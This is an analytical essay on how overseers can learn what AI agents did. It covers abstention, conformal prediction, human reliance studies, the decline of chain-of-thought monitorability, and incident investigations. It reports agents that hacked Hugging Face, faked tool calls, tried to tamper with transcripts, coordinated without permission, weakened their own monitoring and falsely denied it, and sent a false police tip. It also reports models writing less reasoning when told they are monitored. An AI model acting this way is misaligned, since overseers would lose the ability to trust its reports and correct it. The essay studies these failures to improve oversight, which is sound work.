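The reasoning text often contained doubts that the final answer left out. An overseer might therefore learn more from a helper's reasoning than from its final answer. Reading the reasoning might also raise more false alarms, since some models habitually write "Wait" and question themselves. Instructions that described when to abstain also helped, without causing many more unnecessary abstentions.

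The models in *AbstentionBench* are now old, but later ones had the same problem. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified questions, although they did well on solvable ones. Models sometimes detected that information was missing and answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models had internal information about whether a problem was solvable but failed to express it. In such cases the helper has the information that the overseer needs, and better training could get the helper to report it.

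Researchers have begun training models to abstain. Ordinary reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between noticing that evidence is insufficient and abstaining, but didn't close it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a gain in its title, which fits the earlier finding that more reasoning often hurt abstention. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to put the exact words "I don't know" in its answer. A program can then count abstentions without an AI judge, which helps because the judge in *AbstentionBench* was right only 88% of the time.

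### Returning a set or an error rate

In *selective answering*, a helper answers only if its confidence passes a threshold. Developers can choose the threshold to keep the error rate below a target, but they have to decide whether to measure that rate over all questions or only over the ones answered. If a helper answers 10 of 100 questions and gets 4 wrong, its error rate is 4% over all questions but 40% over those it answered. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that the second rate is more useful, since anyone can see whether the helper answered. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also controls the second rate.

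*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers. Take the 16 processes that might have deleted a database table, and suppose an overseer has 99 earlier incidents with known culprits. In each one, the helper gives every process a probability, and the overseer records the score

s = 1 − (probability given to the true culprit).

The overseer then sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest, τ. In a new incident, the set contains every process with a probability of at least 1 − τ. This set includes the true culprit with at least 90% probability.

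The proof requires the new incident to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that the 100 incidents were equally likely to come in any order. The new score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, for n earlier cases and an error rate α, the overseer takes the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The guarantee holds even if the helper is poor, but the sets will be larger. If τ is 0.95, the set contains every process with a probability of at least 5%. When the log contains no evidence about which process is the culprit, an honest helper assigns each one a probability of 1/16, or 6.25%, so the set contains all 16. An overseer who reads the set can see that the log isn't enough to identify the culprit.

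Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, break an answer into separate claims and delete the least certain ones, because a list of every possible written answer would be unmanageable. They use earlier answers to calibrate how much to delete, so that everything left is correct with a chosen probability. With GPT-4, the share of fully correct answers rose from 30% to 80% on one set of factual questions and from 75% to 95% on maths problems, and most of the claims were kept. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites uncertain claims in less specific terms. A helper that did this might report that an agent edited a file "in the afternoon" instead of at 14:03.

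Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee counts an empty report as correct, so it doesn't protect against omissions. The write-up that left out the deception in the Hugging Face pull request could also have counted as correct, as long as every statement in it was true. *CARE* (2026), a system for medical summaries, controls hallucinations and omissions separately. A similar system could limit how much a helper leaves out when it reports on a transcript, but it couldn't supply information missing from the transcript itself.

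### What a 90% guarantee leaves open

The conformal guarantee holds only on average across cases. In the permission example, a method that always returned the single answer "asked" would meet a 90% target despite being wrong about every unauthorised edit.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) shows a milder version of this problem. When calibrated on questions about inventions and landmarks together, the standard method met its target overall but not within each category, while the paper's adaptive method came close in both. No method can guarantee the same accuracy in every individual case without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that, when predicting a number from continuously varying data, any method with such a guarantee would have to return ranges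 of infinite average length.

An overseer could calibrate separately on an important type of case, such as sabotage, but only with enough known examples. Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem covers error rates down to 1/(n + 1) with n examples, so a 99% guarantee for sabotage requires at least 99 known cases.

The guarantee can also fail when the helper's circumstances change. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, found that changing the settings used to run a model, such as its numerical precision, can break a guarantee even when the questions stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found in experiments that coverage fell from 90% to 74% when models saw others agree on a wrong answer.

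Opoku (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, found that calibrating on an agent's final answers alone can miss failures in its searches and tool use, while calibrating on whole runs kept the risk below the target.

Deception is harder to allow for. Overseers can calibrate only on incidents where they eventually learned what happened, so the calibration data leave out any deception they never discovered. An agent that alters its log in a new way is not exchangeable with the agents they caught.

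### How often people accept a wrong account

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's program contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, so they had access to evidence of the defects.

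Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair. They saw their results halfway through. They fixed 28% of the defects before that and 51% after, but their confidence barely changed.

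Visible failures seemed to make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These are small numbers, and the tasks varied in difficulty.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied summaries of what a web-browsing agent had done. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed the estimate, and none of the three went on to find the right answer.

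The researchers then tested three kinds of summary with 12 people. When the agent's result was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the ranking is uncertain. People who accepted wrong results often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One participant preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent could not find.

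The final design built on the checklist and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. With 12 new participants, accuracy was 77% with this design and 73% with the ordinary display, which is not a meaningful difference. But when people wrongly accepted a result, their average confidence was higher with the new design (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The marks followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick, and the display could not flag missing evidence that the agent had failed to recognize.

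### Sources, confidence labels and second opinions

Most evidence on sources and labels comes from general question answering, not oversight. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people answers to difficult factual questions. The table shows how often people agreed with wrong answers.

| What came with the wrong answer | Agreement |
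|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% |
| An explanation | 83% |
| Links to sources | 68% |
| Both | 77% |

Links reduced misplaced agreement, but adding an explanation cancelled most of the benefit. More than half of the participants (189) never clicked a link. People also agreed less often when an explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%), but looking for contradictions won't help them spot filler that fits the rest of the explanation. The study used questions that most people in a pilot had answered wrongly, which probably raised all of these figures.

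Uncertainty labels have mixed effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more without making them better at finding errors. A single label for the AI's whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking uncertainty about how parts of the AI's answer relate led people to check outside sources less, apparently because they relied on the labels instead.

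An overseer might have a second AI model do the checking. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by AI overseers on compliance tasks and found that elaborate accounts of a process didn't make them miss errors, but some of them confidently rejected correct work. The evidence against a wrong answer was always visible in these tasks, so the experiment didn't test how AI overseers judge an incomplete record.

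Another option is to divide the work between people and AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this by having raters judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI rater that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time and the human vote was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

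The researchers then showed people different parts of the AI rater's output for these difficult sentences. Seeing its reasoning and verdict together helped when the verdict was right and did harm when it was wrong. Two opposing AI arguments, a simple form of debate, made no clear difference. Search results with selected quotations worked best, raising individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI rater was right and doing no harm where it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). When people voted using this evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

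By a later round, the raters had more practice, and their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. On the difficult sentences, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the AI rater's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than they were on their own.

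## Evidence from deployed systems and incident investigations

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually had an answer key, because they had planted the secret or designed the task so that the result showed what the model had done. Investigators of a real incident study genuine behaviour, but they have no answer key and seldom have a second way to find out what happened.

### How much reasoning still reaches the text

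In May 2026, Taylor drew on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and internal analysis to forecast that AI oversight would become harder. UK AISI then began using pre-release tests of leading models to track the properties that monitoring depends on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

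One test measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese technology news article on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models could only solve problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

Korbak and colleagues argued that reading chain of thought is useful because a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the text. That may still be true, but Astra can do much more reasoning before it needs the text. If an earlier model's written reasoning contained no trace of a plan that would take a person 20 minutes to work out, an overseer had some reason to think there was no plan. That reason is much weaker for Astra, though how much weaker is unclear, because planning misconduct may be harder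 to do silently than a maths problem of the same length.

What an overseer can conclude from reasoning that mentions no violation can depend heavily on how often the agent mentions its violations, just as the value of a model's denial depends on how often it admits them. Suppose 10% of edits are unauthorised. If the agent mentions 95% of its violations, an edit whose reasoning mentions none has about a 0.6% chance of being unauthorised, but if it mentions only half, the chance is about 5%. The reasoning looks the same in both cases, so the overseer needs another source of evidence for the disclosure rate.

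UK AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models do this better than earlier ones, but they still struggle to keep it up when their reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. The results show that a topic can be missing because the model chose to leave it out, which matters most if the model has a reason to hide it. They don't show how often models leave things out in real use, because the models in these tests were explicitly told to do so.

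Models also consider whether they are being tested. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon produced reasoning that included a statement that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. The 96% rate alone doesn't show that Mythos could tell tests from ordinary use, because it may consider the possibility just as often in ordinary use. An overseer would need to know both rates. Still, when a model considers this in nearly every test run, overseers have less reason to assume that it behaves the same way elsewhere.

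凤凰网科技 reports that in OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. The evidence an overseer gets then depends on the overseer as well as on the model. Error rates that researchers measure when the agent doesn't know about the monitor may be too low for an agent that does.

UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

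### The dispute over Astra

Astra's release in September 2026 started a public argument about whether anyone could monitor it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers said the model appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI had reported much the same in Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. The card describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and says that Astra can do far more tasks without any chain of thought.

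Both sides therefore accepted that the signal had weakened but disagreed about how much that mattered. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned against a race into unmonitorability. In the 2025 paper, he, Korbak and their co-authors also asked developers to measure and report monitorability. Critics could reply that OpenAI released the model anyway, although in its November study of monitorability across a model's lifecycle, the company still calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases.

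The best argument for the release is that a model can become safer and harder to monitor at the same time, a possibility that Mills (2026) raises in *AI models are becoming unknowable*. A model that misbehaves less often needs less monitoring, but part of the evidence that it misbehaves less often comes from monitoring it. If a new model's monitors raise half as many alarms as the old one's, the new model may be misbehaving half as often, or it may be misbehaving just as often while the monitors miss more. Counting alarms can't separate these explanations, but tests in which the outcome itself reveals misconduct can do so for the kinds of misconduct they cover.

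People also disagreed about the cause. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites press reports that Astra is a *looped transformer*, which passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. The loop returns information to earlier layers directly instead of through the written text, so the model can reason for longer without writing. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the reports.

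UK AISI's maths result can't show whether the model is looped. A looped model could solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning, but so might an ordinary model that had become able to do more in each pass. The difference matters because a developer could let a looped model run more loops, which would move still more reasoning out of the text. To tell which kind of model it is, an outsider would need details of the design, which Davies and Bearman want developers to show to qualified third parties.

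Astra isn't an isolated case. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's past models, though it still describes the model's reasoning as legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its Mythos models.

### Finding out what the records left out

The Hugging Face investigation shows what outsiders can reconstruct when a model's reasoning is still readable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page technical post-mortem by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by outside researchers, Wijk and colleagues, published the same day. Neither report fully checks the other, because OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication or set out to confirm its claims.

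OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. Three other questions were out of scope: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. These questions concern what the model is inclined to do, and even a good reconstruction of one week may leave them open.

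The first transcripts were a poor sample. OpenAI provided about 80 and then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. The investigators could not tell from these how many other transcripts existed, but they could check the ones they had against the agents' message board.

Of 100 random messages, 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI's more detailed search traced six. OpenAI then took about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

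OpenAI then provided a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for the message board's address. When the investigators repeated their test, they traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the new set. One miss in 100 gives 95% confidence that agents missing from the set wrote less than about 4.7% of the messages. For six of the 99, the investigators found the agent but not the action in which it wrote the message, so their estimate of the share of activity recorded is lower, at a bit over 90%.

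The additional data changed the investigators' findings as well as their confidence in them. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had succeeded in faking tool calls, which an earlier search for deception had missed. A report based on the first 285 transcripts could have described each one accurately and still omitted this finding.

Other gaps were permanent. On July 6, before the main attack, OpenAI erased an earlier message board when it switched to a fresh copy of the software hosting it. The investigators saw one transcript from before the switch. OpenAI copied the main board on July 20. By then, agents had obtained administrator access to a cluster running the same software and could have altered the messages. Wijk and colleagues considered this unlikely because every attempt they saw to delete or edit messages had failed, but they couldn't rule it out.

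### What the AI helpers counted

GPT-5.6 Sol searched the transcripts in twelve sweeps, each for a single kind of behaviour. It explained each passage it flagged and rated the passage's importance from 1 to 5. Another helper then read the highest-rated passages along with a random sample, looked into some of the transcripts and wrote up its conclusions. The work used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

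The resulting numbers depend on how the helper interpreted its instructions. One sweep found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Some earlier estimates were about 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted other kinds of interference with the scorer. Both figures could be correct because they measure different things. A sweep for agents that considered alerting a person returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real, and none of those agents went on to alert anyone.

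The sweep counted 96 transcripts with faked tool calls. The investigators knew from other evidence that the agent that founded the message board had also faked tool calls, but the sweep missed those, so the true number is higher. They can't say how much higher, because one known miss doesn't show how often the helper makes this error.

A comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objects to relying on this helper at all. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the helper was reading evidence about other copies of itself. The commenter said this might be acceptable now but would fail badly if the models really were scheming together. The reply said that OpenAI had let the investigators come back twice for more data. That is a fair defence of OpenAI's cooperation, but more transcripts don't help if the model reading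 them is dishonest.

Wijk and colleagues make the same criticism of their own work. They noticed no lies, but weren't confident they would have detected any. They also believe that a person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the helpers' mistakes, though nobody could have read so much in six days.

### Inferring motives from reasoning text

To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had helpers read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined during its busiest hour. The helpers could assign more than one motive to each agent.

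| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents mentioned nearly four motives each on average, so the table doesn't show which motives drove their behavior. When a helper had to pick one main motive per agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues caution that these two were often hard to tell apart. An agent would look for records of earlier attempts whether it wanted to learn how the scorer worked or to copy an answer. The investigators also had no time to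 check the classifications in detail.

The agents' actions support part of this account, independently of their reasoning text. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the *flag*, the piece of data that proves a task complete, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. But they kept researching ways to make the flag look legitimately obtained, which makes sense if they believed, as they wrote in their reasoning, that the scorer also read their transcripts. An agent that knew there was no such check could have just submitted the flag. The actions don't show which motive came first for any one agent.

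An experiment might have separated the motives. Investigators could have restarted agents from just before they joined, told some of them that the scorer didn't read transcripts, and seen how many still attacked Hugging Face. But about 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The investigators had the text of the agents' reasoning, but they couldn't query the model to test what would have changed its decisions. According to OpenAI, its own researchers couldn't query the model either.

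Some events remained unexplained even with most of the record available. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that a helper had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators think something external ended the runs, because they had seen no agents discussing a shared deadline, but they didn't examine the ends of the transcripts to check. They therefore don't know whether the agents would have reached their goal with more time.

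The published account also omits some of the evidence the investigators saw. Their private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, with paraphrases for some of the rest. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction.

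UK AISI investigated an incident in its own testing, which Wijk and colleagues mention when noting that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. Outside investigators at OpenAI depended on the company to find and hand over the right records, and at first they received records of less than a third of the relevant activity. An organisation that investigates its own tests doesn't have to ask another one for the logs, but its readers have to trust it to report its own mistakes. Similar behaviour in two places is also evidence that the message boards weren't peculiar to one company's models, which investigators couldn't have determined from the Hugging Face transcripts alone.

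OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring chain of thought would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. The transcripts survive, so someone could test this claim by running the monitor on them. A fair test would also include many ordinary transcripts, because a monitor that flags everything would catch every attack. It would also have to use the monitor as it was in July, since one adjusted after the incident would have an unfair advantage.

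### Agents that weakened their monitoring

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent works around any obstacle to its task, but said it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

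OpenAI could establish that the agents had weakened the monitoring and that one agent's denial was false, but it could not determine why. Given the same instructions, an over-persistent agent could have taken the same steps as an agent that wanted to avoid oversight. The denial may reflect a wish to hide something, but OpenAI found in its tests of confessions that models also make false statements about their work because they are confused.

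Readable reasoning doesn't necessarily explain a model's behaviour. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but that their reasoning remained transparent in those cases. It adds that METR found no evidence of successful tampering with the reasoning. If these findings cover the two October cases, OpenAI could read the agents' reasoning clearly and still couldn't explain their behaviour.

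The two explanations predict different behaviour in other situations. If an agent weakens monitoring only because it gets in the way of the task, it should leave the monitoring alone when the task doesn't require touching it. An agent that wants to escape oversight might weaken it whenever it has an opportunity. Running the agent many times in both situations could distinguish the explanations, unless the agent recognised the runs as tests. Like other reruns, these would not directly show the motive in the original cases.

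### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

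These judgments are consistent because they answer different questions. If only a misaligned model would cause such a catastrophe, then

P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned).

Suppose current models are so limited that even a misaligned one would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is then at most 1 in 1,000, whatever the probability of misalignment. METR reasoned this way. It agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. In the terms used earlier, the evidence bounded the risk but left the models' alignment unidentified.

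A bound that rests on limited capabilities may stop holding as models improve. If the second probability rises to 1 in 10, the bound on the overall risk also rises to 1 in 10, even if the model's goals haven't changed. To keep the bound low, Anthropic would need good evidence about the first probability, which METR found lacking.

METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which makes a "low risk" result weaker evidence. If an assessment would produce that result 90% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high, a reader who started out thinking the two equally likely would move only from 50% to 53% in favour of low risk. METR gave no such figures, but its concern was about the second rate, which nobody had measured.

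After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the published report could have reasoned correctly and still trusted the monitoring too much.

### Why incidents don't give error rates

A single well-documented case can show that a behavior occurs. The Hugging Face incident showed that agents can coordinate without permission and fake parts of their records, so these possibilities no longer have to be argued from theory. Incidents also reveal problems that the designers of controlled tests may not think of, such as agents volunteering for experiments that would ruin their own scores so that other agents could learn from the results.

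It is much harder to learn from incidents how well oversight works. The share of misconduct that a monitor catches is

detected cases / all cases,

and the second number includes the cases that nobody has discovered. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Nineteen detected cases could be nearly all of them or a small fraction. Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, list further incidents from the same year. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, and independent researchers discovered the attack only later. In another, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

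For the same reason, an increase in reported incidents might mean that agents misbehave more, that companies run more of them, or that people have started looking for misbehavior. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how many runs there were and how thoroughly people searched them.

Investigators can sometimes estimate how many cases they missed by running two different searches. If a second sweep for faked tool calls flagged 40 transcripts, and 32 of them were among the 96 found by the first, then the first sweep found 80% of the second sweep's cases. If it also found 80% of all cases, the total would be about 120. The calculation assumes that the two searches make independent errors, that every flagged transcript is a real case and that all fakes are equally easy to find. Two helpers built on the same model would tend to miss the same fakes, and neither would flag a fake good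 enough to fool any reader. The estimate would then be too low, and the investigators would not know.

The Hugging Face investigators could measure the completeness of their transcripts because the agents had left a second record on the message board. They had no second record of the agents' motives or of fakes too subtle to spot. Controlled tests of monitors give error rates because the researchers know the answers, but those rates apply to real incidents only if the misconduct in the tests is as easy to detect as real misconduct.

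### What developers could disclose and keep

Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly publish a small set of measurements of monitorability. They scored 21 candidates for qualities such as how informative they are and whether outsiders could verify them, and chose one for each of five conditions that monitoring requires:

- *Access*: qualified third parties can see the raw chain of thought and relevant details of the model's design.
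- *Naturalness*: a legibility score shows how easily a person can follow the reasoning.
- *Faithfulness*: a set of tests shows whether the reasoning matches the computation behind the answer.
- *Detection*: developers report what share of harmful behaviours evade the monitor.
- *Uplift*: developers report how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the actions alone.

The order matters because a failure early in the list can spoil every later measurement. If a model stops putting its reasoning into text, a monitor may learn very little from the remaining text, even if it is still legible. Outsiders also need access to the reasoning text to reproduce scores on the other four measurements. But developers have reasons to refuse access. Competitors could train their own models on the raw reasoning, which also sometimes contains dangerous information.

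Davies and Bearman audited public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that no company reported all five measurements, though each was reported by at least one. Most of the published figures come from the companies' private tests, so Davies and Bearman recommend repeating the audit with deeper access, either through evaluators who work inside the companies or through an independent verification organisation.

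They don't prescribe particular tests, so that developers can use the best available methods and have less opportunity to tailor a model to a known test. As a result, two companies' scores may not be comparable. OpenAI has taken a step towards a common standard by releasing data and code for many of its monitorability tests, though some tests use private data, so outsiders can't repeat all of them. It has also added results to the system cards of several older models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking. Scores from one set of tests on successive models can show a trend even if the absolute numbers are hard to interpret.

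Voluntary disclosure also has a limited effect on what companies do. Davies and Bearman hope that publishing the measurements would discourage companies from letting monitorability decline and assure each company that its competitors were accepting the same burdens. But they acknowledge that OpenAI published the decline in Astra's monitorability, attracted heavy scrutiny and released the model anyway. Reporting is less voluntary in the European Union. Constantin describes how the EU's code of practice for AI developers turns the request in the 2025 position paper into a filing to the EU's AI Office. O'Keefe and Winter make a legal argument that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability.

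None of the five measurements would show what happened in a particular incident. The detection rate, for instance, has to come from cases where someone already knows the behaviour was harmful. Investigators need records of the incident itself, and the Hugging Face case suggests which ones to keep. If the exact time of each action had been recorded, the investigators would not have had to reconstruct it. A log that survived container resets would have preserved the 3% to 4% of the agents' activity that the investigators estimate was erased. Regular copies of the message board, stored where the agents couldn't reach them, would have shown whether anyone had altered the board before July 20.

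The model itself is the hardest evidence to keep safely. OpenAI had good security reasons to deactivate a model that had just taken part in an attack. But a copy in an isolated system, available only to vetted investigators, would have let investigators rerun the agents and test whether the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer had led them to attack Hugging Face.
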